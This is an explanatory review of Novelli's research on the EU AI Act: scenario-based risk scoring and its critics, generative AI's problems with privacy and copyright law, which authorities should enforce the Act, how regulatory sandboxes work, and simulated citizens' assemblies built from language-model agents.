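Novelli and his co-authors think the case for using scenarios is strongest for general-purpose AI, because lawmakers cannot look at a field of use and predict which rights it will affect. In the 2023 paper, they applied the determinants to a chatbot like ChatGPT. The hazards included poor training data, and the exposed values included copyright and privacy. One response was to add noise to the training data, which makes it harder for an attacker to extract personal information.

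In the 2024 paper, Novelli and his co-authors say that scenarios seem to be the only way to regulate general-purpose AI models in detail without treating them all alike. The final Act instead sorts the models by capability, and sorts only the products built on them by use. Gowling WLG explains in *EU AI Act Commission publishes draft guidelines* that a provider whose system has several potential uses must describe them so that each can be assessed. This resembles what Novelli and his co-authors wanted, but without their determinants or scores. Assessing each use could also take a great deal of work, since a general-purpose model may have far more possible uses than a product with one purpose.

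### Can anyone put a score on a right?

The formula multiplies and divides scores for different rights, which makes sense only if the rights are commensurable, or measurable on a common scale. Many legal scholars doubt that they are. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) describes fundamental rights as hardly comparable and says that human dignity should not be balanced against other rights at all. It also warns that assessors may ignore risks they have not managed to quantify.

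The legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero objects to the trade-off itself. In *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024), he argues that the assessment under Article 27 starts from rights and does not place them on the same level as economic interests. A high risk to a fundamental right is unacceptable unless the Act makes an exception. On this view, a system's benefits could not offset the harm to a defendant's rights.

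Novelli and his co-authors admit that their model assumes commensurability, but reply that, as the economist Amartya Sen has shown, people can still choose rationally between values that have no common measure. This reply supports the general idea of balancing more than it supports the formula, because people can judge one harm to be worse than another without being able to say that it is four times worse.

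They also answer two practical objections:

- **Cost.** Assessing every scenario in detail might put companies off using AI. The authors accept this for the short term. They suggest that the EU list the main drivers for each field, that companies automate part of the work, and that the system start with only a few deployers. They expect lower compliance costs later to make up for the early expense, but offer no figures.
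- **Differences between countries.** National authorities might treat the same system differently. The authors reply that good risk assessment has to reflect its context, and that the Commission and the EU Court of Justice would keep control. Common abstract weights would also help, but here they run into a difficulty of their own. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that nobody can assign compulsory numerical values to EU rights in advance.

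### Severity first, and the danger of "risk hacking"

Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) defend a more modest kind of measurement in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*. They think assessors can rank how severely AI systems interfere with rights, much as courts do when they decide that one right outweighs another. They also found that the Commission had still not published a specific method for calculating risk, so the gap that Novelli and his co-authors identified was still open in August 2026.

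On their reading of the Act, an assessor should ask how severe a harm would be before asking how likely it is. Multiplying severity by likelihood can make a grave but rare harm look mild. Novelli's matrix does not multiply them, but it has the same weakness in its left-hand column, where a serious harm can count as minimal risk.

Novelli and his co-authors also warn of "risk hacking", where a company chooses the assessment method that gives its system a lower risk level. For example, a company that counted only recorded harms could collect little data, find no harm and report a zero probability of harm.

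The risk category can also depend on what is counted. Suppose software that predicts reoffending causes a serious harm in one of every 10,000 assessments. The likelihood per assessment is 0.01%, which is minimal risk in Novelli's matrix. But if courts run 100,000 assessments a year, at least one such harm is almost certain that year, and the same row of the matrix gives "unacceptable". The paper does not specify whether to use the likelihood per assessment or per year. A list of drivers from the Commission would not settle this, because both calculations can start from the same drivers. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations of probability, which would make this kind of choice easier to notice.

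### Later versions of the method

In the 2025 chapter, Ferrigno and colleagues keep the determinants and the scenarios but replace the weight formula. They rank the rights at stake in each scenario and ask which ones the system promotes or "demotes" (hinders). If it demotes the first right, the assessor moves to the next. The reasoning is *defeasible*, so new information can overturn a conclusion. For instance, evidence of bias could overturn the case for a system that had seemed justified.

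Novelli and his co-authors give the example of a provider that trains an AI system on patients' records without consent during a deadly pandemic. Privacy ranks first and public health second. The system demotes privacy and promotes public health, so public health prevails in this scenario. They do not claim that public health outranks privacy in general, and think any ranking of rights in the abstract is hard to defend.

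At the end of the chapter, the authors define a numerical score for comparing sets of scenarios. A right in position *x* of a ranking of *y* rights has a value of *y/x*. The assessor adds the values of the rights that prevail and subtracts the values of those that the system demotes. In the pandemic case, public health adds 2/2 = 1 and privacy subtracts 2/1 = 2, for a total of −1. A higher total means less legal risk, so a provider could improve its score by designing the system for other uses.

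This means no one has to invent a weight for privacy. But the first of two rights now counts exactly twice as much as the second, and the chapter gives no reason for that ratio. The problem of commensurability is smaller than in the 2024 paper, but it remains. The chapter offers a conceptual framework and leaves the full formal model and the algorithms for later work.

Novelli also applied the risk-based approach outside the Act in an April 2025 article on autonomous weapon systems. In 2026 he returned to measurement in a preprint with Sass and Zio, "Quantifying values: The problem of AI risk". Gasiola and colleagues cite it among studies that propose rating scales or other parameters for judging how severe an impact is.

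## Generative AI, enforcement of the AI Act, and digital democracy

Since 2024, Novelli has written about practical questions that remain after an AI system is assigned a risk level under the AI Act. These include how companies that train language models must comply with privacy and copyright law, which public bodies should check their work, and how companies can test their systems before selling them. He has also written about using simulations to design citizens' assemblies.

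### Generative AI and the gaps in EU law

In *Generative AI in EU law* (2024), Novelli, Casolari and colleagues argued that the EU did not seem adequately prepared for generative AI. Novelli worked on every part of the study except intellectual property, which Hacker and Spedicato covered.

The proposed AI Liability Directive was difficult to apply to general-purpose models because its disclosure rules and its presumption of a causal link were aimed at high-risk systems. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Novelli and his co-authors thought this a poor measure of danger because it ignores what people use the model for. In recruitment, for example, a model that helps to screen CVs may carry less risk than one that conducts interviews, where bias could be more common and human oversight weaker.

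They proposed extending the disclosure rules and the presumption to all general-purpose models, with exemptions for low-risk uses such as video games. They also wanted courts to judge developers partly on how well they control the randomness of a model's output and monitor it for errors. A developer facing a claim would have to hand over a report of the incident, logs of the user's exchanges with the model, and documentation of the training data.

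The Commission's withdrawal of the directive in 2025 ended the first part of this plan. The revised Product Liability Directive partly achieves the rest. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it lets a court order a maker to disclose evidence regardless of the AI system's risk class. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. But the revised directive does not list the records a maker must keep, so a victim could win a disclosure order and find that no useful logs exist.

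#### Privacy

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires anyone who uses personal data to have a legal basis. A developer that collects text from the web cannot ask everyone mentioned in it for consent, so it has to argue that its legitimate interests outweigh the interests of those people. Whether they do depends on the facts of each case.

This route is not available for sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. The EU Court of Justice widened that category in 2023, when it ruled that data can count as sensitive even if it only allows someone to infer such a trait. Much ordinary web text could meet that test. Novelli and his co-authors therefore called for a new exemption for AI training, with strong safeguards.

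Novelli and his co-authors also argue that a language model can itself be personal data. They compare it to a compressed and encrypted file, because an attacker can sometimes extract information about a real person from the model. If a court agreed, that person could in theory demand the deletion of the whole model. They prefer machine unlearning to deletion, although they accept that it is technically difficult and may leave traces. Hamburg's data protection authority had taken the opposite view of whether models are personal data, partly because some extraction methods are illegal. Novelli and his co-authors reply that people most need protection from illegal attacks.

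False statements about people raise a different problem, because the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. Novelli and his co-authors expect regulators to act only on significant errors. A wrong birthday might not matter, but an invented quotation from an election candidate probably would.

EU bodies have since moved towards the authors' position on two of these points. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, accepted that legitimate interests can justify AI training and said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. In November 2025, the Commission proposed an exception for sensitive data in AI development, in a separate bill from the AI Act amendments that took effect in July 2026.

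#### Copyright and cybersecurity

EU copyright law lets companies copy works for "text and data mining" (automated analysis) unless the owner has opted out. It was unclear whether this exception covers all stages of building a model. Novelli and his co-authors recommended reading it broadly, to cover validation and testing as well as training, and requiring developers to detect and respect opt-outs. The AI Act now imposes that duty on providers of general-purpose models.

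A broad reading would not remove every obstacle. Copyright exceptions must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and Novelli and his co-authors note that many AI products arguably compete with the material they learned from. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI, holding that the exception did not cover song lyrics its models had memorised.

The authors think that output imitating a writer's style does not infringe copyright in most European countries, but output reproducing protected passages can. The user who wrote the prompt would be liable first, and the developer might be too. Under the usual view, text that a model writes with little human input gets no copyright. One solution they mention is to treat the model like an employee, so that a business using it would own the text.

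Novelli and his co-authors also identified a cybersecurity gap for smaller general-purpose models. The AI Act requires security measures for high-risk systems and for models with systemic risk, but thousands of products may depend on a model below the systemic-risk threshold. Fixing a flaw once in the model is cheaper than fixing it in every product. They therefore wanted to add all general-purpose AI to the list of "important" products in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. That list includes browsers and operating systems. The EU adopted the law in October 2024 without this addition.

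They also suggested widening the Digital Services Act so that online platforms would have to deal with AI-generated misinformation even when it is lawful. This is one of their weaker proposals because they do not weigh it against freedom of expression.

### Should data protection authorities enforce the AI Act?

Each member state must appoint at least one market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems on the market and can order a company to correct or withdraw them. In June 2025, Novelli announced a working paper, *Should Data Protection Authorities Enforce the AI Act?*, which draws on enforcement data from across the EU. Its starting point is that most AI systems process some personal data.

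Data protection authorities had already asked to enforce the AI Act. In July 2024, the European Data Protection Board argued that they had experience of how AI affects fundamental rights, the German news site heise reported. Mazur similarly finds, in *What should be the role of DPAs in enforcing the EU AI Act?*, that they are well suited to overseeing high-risk systems, and reports that most have already handled cases about automated decisions.

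Some authorities are more active than others. Slaughter and May's *To enforce or not AI divides regulators* describes two large fines that the Italian authority issued within six months, €15 million to OpenAI and €5 million to Luka, which makes the Replika companion chatbot. The law firm adds that AI enforcement is picking up "at least for some" authorities.

Fines under the GDPR are also only partial evidence that a data protection authority is suited to enforce the AI Act, which requires judging whether a system is accurate, robust and properly documented. A surgical robot could injure a patient without any misuse of personal data, and a medical device regulator would be better placed to find out why.

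The Act makes the European Data Protection Supervisor the market surveillance authority for the EU's own institutions. The Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, told members of the European Parliament in March 2026 that many early commentators had taken this as a hint to member states (*Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*, 2026). The Act also requires a data protection authority, or a body with equivalent independence, for some sensitive uses, such as policing and border control.

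For other uses, governments have made different choices:

- Italy gave market surveillance mainly to its national cybersecurity agency, despite its data protection authority's record on AI.
- Spain created a new agency for AI.
- Denmark divided the work between its digital agency, its data protection authority and its court administration.

### How a regulatory sandbox works

Authorities also have to help companies comply, partly through the regulatory sandboxes that member states must set up, alone or together. *Getting Regulatory Sandboxes Right*, a July 2025 working paper by Novelli, Hacker, Simon McDougall, Morley, Rotolo and Floridi, explains how these should run. EUSAiR, an EU-funded project that supports AI sandboxes, supported the paper.

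One of their examples is a start-up developing software that helps doctors make clinical decisions, which is a high-risk use. It would go through five steps:

1. **Application.** The start-up shows that it is eligible and explains what it wants to test. Small companies have priority and normally pay nothing.
2. **Preparation.** The start-up and the authority write a "sandbox plan" that sets out the aims, methods and duration of the test.
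3. **Testing.** The authority explains what the law requires while the start-up trains and tests the software. Under strict conditions, the start-up can reuse health data that someone collected for another purpose. It can also run trials with real users who have given their consent.
4. **Validation.** The start-up reports its results, and both sides decide whether the software or the plan needs to change.
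5. **Exit.** The authority writes a report, which the start-up can use later to help show that its product complies.

The start-up does not have to meet all the high-risk requirements during the test, because the software is not yet on the market. The authority cannot fine the start-up under the AI Act if it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. But the start-up is still liable if the software harms a patient.

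### What the Act leaves open, and what the authors recommend

The Act does not specify who should be admitted to a sandbox. The Commission has to set common criteria, and national authorities then have some discretion in applying them. The paper cites a comparison of 87 sandbox cases from several industries. The most common criteria were innovativeness (74 cases), public benefit (67) and project maturity (63).

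They expect AI sandboxes to put less weight on novelty than the UK financial regulator's sandbox, which requires "genuine innovation". Software that improves a shop's sales forecasts by 15% might not meet that requirement, but it could still qualify for a sandbox under the AI Act if it was unclear how the law applied to it.

Authorities also have to decide when a project should enter a sandbox, how closely to supervise it and when to stop a test. If these decisions differ between countries, companies may choose the most lenient sandbox, and countries may lower their standards to attract companies. The authors report that a financial technology sandbox in Arizona weakened consumer protection. They recommend "sunset clauses", under which any relaxation of the rules expires unless an evaluation justifies renewing it.

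For the test itself, they advise relaxing few rules at first and, in some cases, bringing the normal ones back gradually. Otherwise, a company may face a "cliff edge" when it leaves the sandbox and suddenly has to comply with everything. They also suggest mock audits by the authorities and a comparison group of companies outside the sandbox. The comparison would help show whether the sandbox made any difference, but they accept that few comparable AI companies would be available.

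For the period after the test, they recommend:

- clear criteria for when a company is ready to leave
- faster conformity assessments based on the exit report
- "conditional market access" for systems that meet set benchmarks in real-world tests
- a European fund for companies that complete the process
- a binding procedure for turning what regulators learn into changes to the rules.

Some of these aims conflict. Conditional market access would make a sandbox more attractive, but it would also give companies a stronger reason to look for a lenient one. The paper also offers limited evidence that sandboxes work. It cites research that found participants in the UK financial sandbox attracted more investment, filed more patents and were more likely to survive. Financial companies often need a licence before they can trade, so help from the regulator may be worth more to them than to most AI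 companies.

The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) uses the paper's division into pre-testing, testing and post-testing. In a policy note, CybeRights (2026) agrees with the paper that authorities must deliberately design sandboxes for learning.

Only one of the 27 member states had a working sandbox when negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the deadline by a year, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026). The delay to the high-risk rules also makes sandboxes less useful for now, since a temporary exemption has little value before the rules apply. Companies might still join for the legal advice and the wider permission to reuse data.

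### Vulnerability, investment services and US policy

In a December 2024 paper, Novelli and Galli review the different meanings of "vulnerability" in the AI Act and argue that one is missing. The Act bans AI that exploits a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation, which treats vulnerability as something particular people have. Elsewhere, the Act uses the word for an imbalance of power between a person and the organisation using the system. An assessor applying Novelli's risk method who looked only for vulnerable groups could therefore miss a healthy, well-off employee whose manager monitors them with AI.

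Novelli has also written about individual sectors. A preprint from September 2025 argues that AI justifies a third version of MiFID, the EU's law on investment services.

In *Two Futures of AI Regulation under the Trump Administration* (March 2025), Novelli, Gaur and Floridi outlined two scenarios for AI governance in the US. A notice of the paper shared by Novelli called the future of AI regulation "anything but clear", and it remained so. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. States have continued to legislate, including on AI personhood. Much of the dispute has therefore been about who may regulate AI, as well as how strictly.

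### Simulating a citizens' assembly

Novelli has also applied the idea of a sandbox to democracy. In a citizens' assembly, members of the public discuss a policy question and make recommendations. Organisers choose whom to invite, how to run the discussion and how to reach a decision, but they can rarely repeat a real assembly under different rules.

In *A Replica for our Democracies?* (2025), Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues suggest trying out the rules on a "digital twin", a computer model that researchers keep up to date with data from the thing it represents. They did not build or test a twin. The final version of the paper appeared in *AI & Society*.

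They describe a simulated group of city residents advising on how to fund environmental projects. The residents, or "agents", would match the city's population in age, income and level of education. Data from online participation platforms would help determine how often the agents speak, vote or stay silent. An agent might become slightly more concerned about the environment after hearing a good argument from a respected participant. Language models could give the agents memories and let them hold conversations.

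The organisers could then run the same assembly under different rules:

| Decision | Options to compare | What the organisers might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to invite | Random selection, weighted selection or volunteers | Whether too many people from one group would drop out |
| How to inform them | Expert talks or background reading | Whether participants would defer too much to experts |
| How to run the discussion | One session or several rounds | Whether hearing opposing views again would reduce polarisation |
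| How to decide | Consensus or majority vote | Whether a faster vote would put some groups at a disadvantage |

The method is less useful for decisions made after an assembly, such as whether to publish its full report. The authors say these depend too much on local circumstances and would mostly require real data. They also stress that the twin should help people design assemblies, not replace the participants.

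### Why the simulation might mislead

Some results would depend on the designers' assumptions. If they set agents to change their minds easily when they hear a good argument, extra rounds of discussion will probably look effective. Data from participation platforms could add to this problem, because their users tend to be more politically engaged than non-users.

Novelli and his co-authors would check the model by simulating a past event, such as the previous year's participatory budget, in which residents help decide how to spend public money. They would then adjust the model until its results matched what happened. This is a sensible start, but a model can reproduce one event and still be wrong about what would happen under different rules. They make a similar point in a footnote, that validation needs data not used to adjust the model. For an assembly, that would mean predicting the results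 of several real assemblies held under different rules.

Language models might not imitate people well enough. The Living Library has a summary of 19 studies that compared people's answers with those of their digital twins. The researchers had given each twin the person's earlier answers to more than 500 questions, yet the average correlation between the twins' answers and the people's was only 0.20. The twins were too similar to one another, relied on stereotypes and were too rational.

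If the agents are too alike, an assembly's organisers could underestimate how much a change in recruitment would affect the discussion. They could also overestimate how far good arguments would settle a disagreement if the agents are too rational.

Individual errors could partly cancel out in a large group, and organisers mainly need to know how the group would behave. Alongside the digital twin paper, *Beyond the Townhall* (2026) cites more encouraging research, a *Nature* article from August 2026 titled *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*. But errors that all lean the same way do not cancel out. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), which deals with digital twins of political parties, the researchers suspect that their agents capture left-wing arguments more accurately than socially conservative ones. If that also happened in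 a simulated assembly, the organisers might unknowingly choose rules that suit one side.
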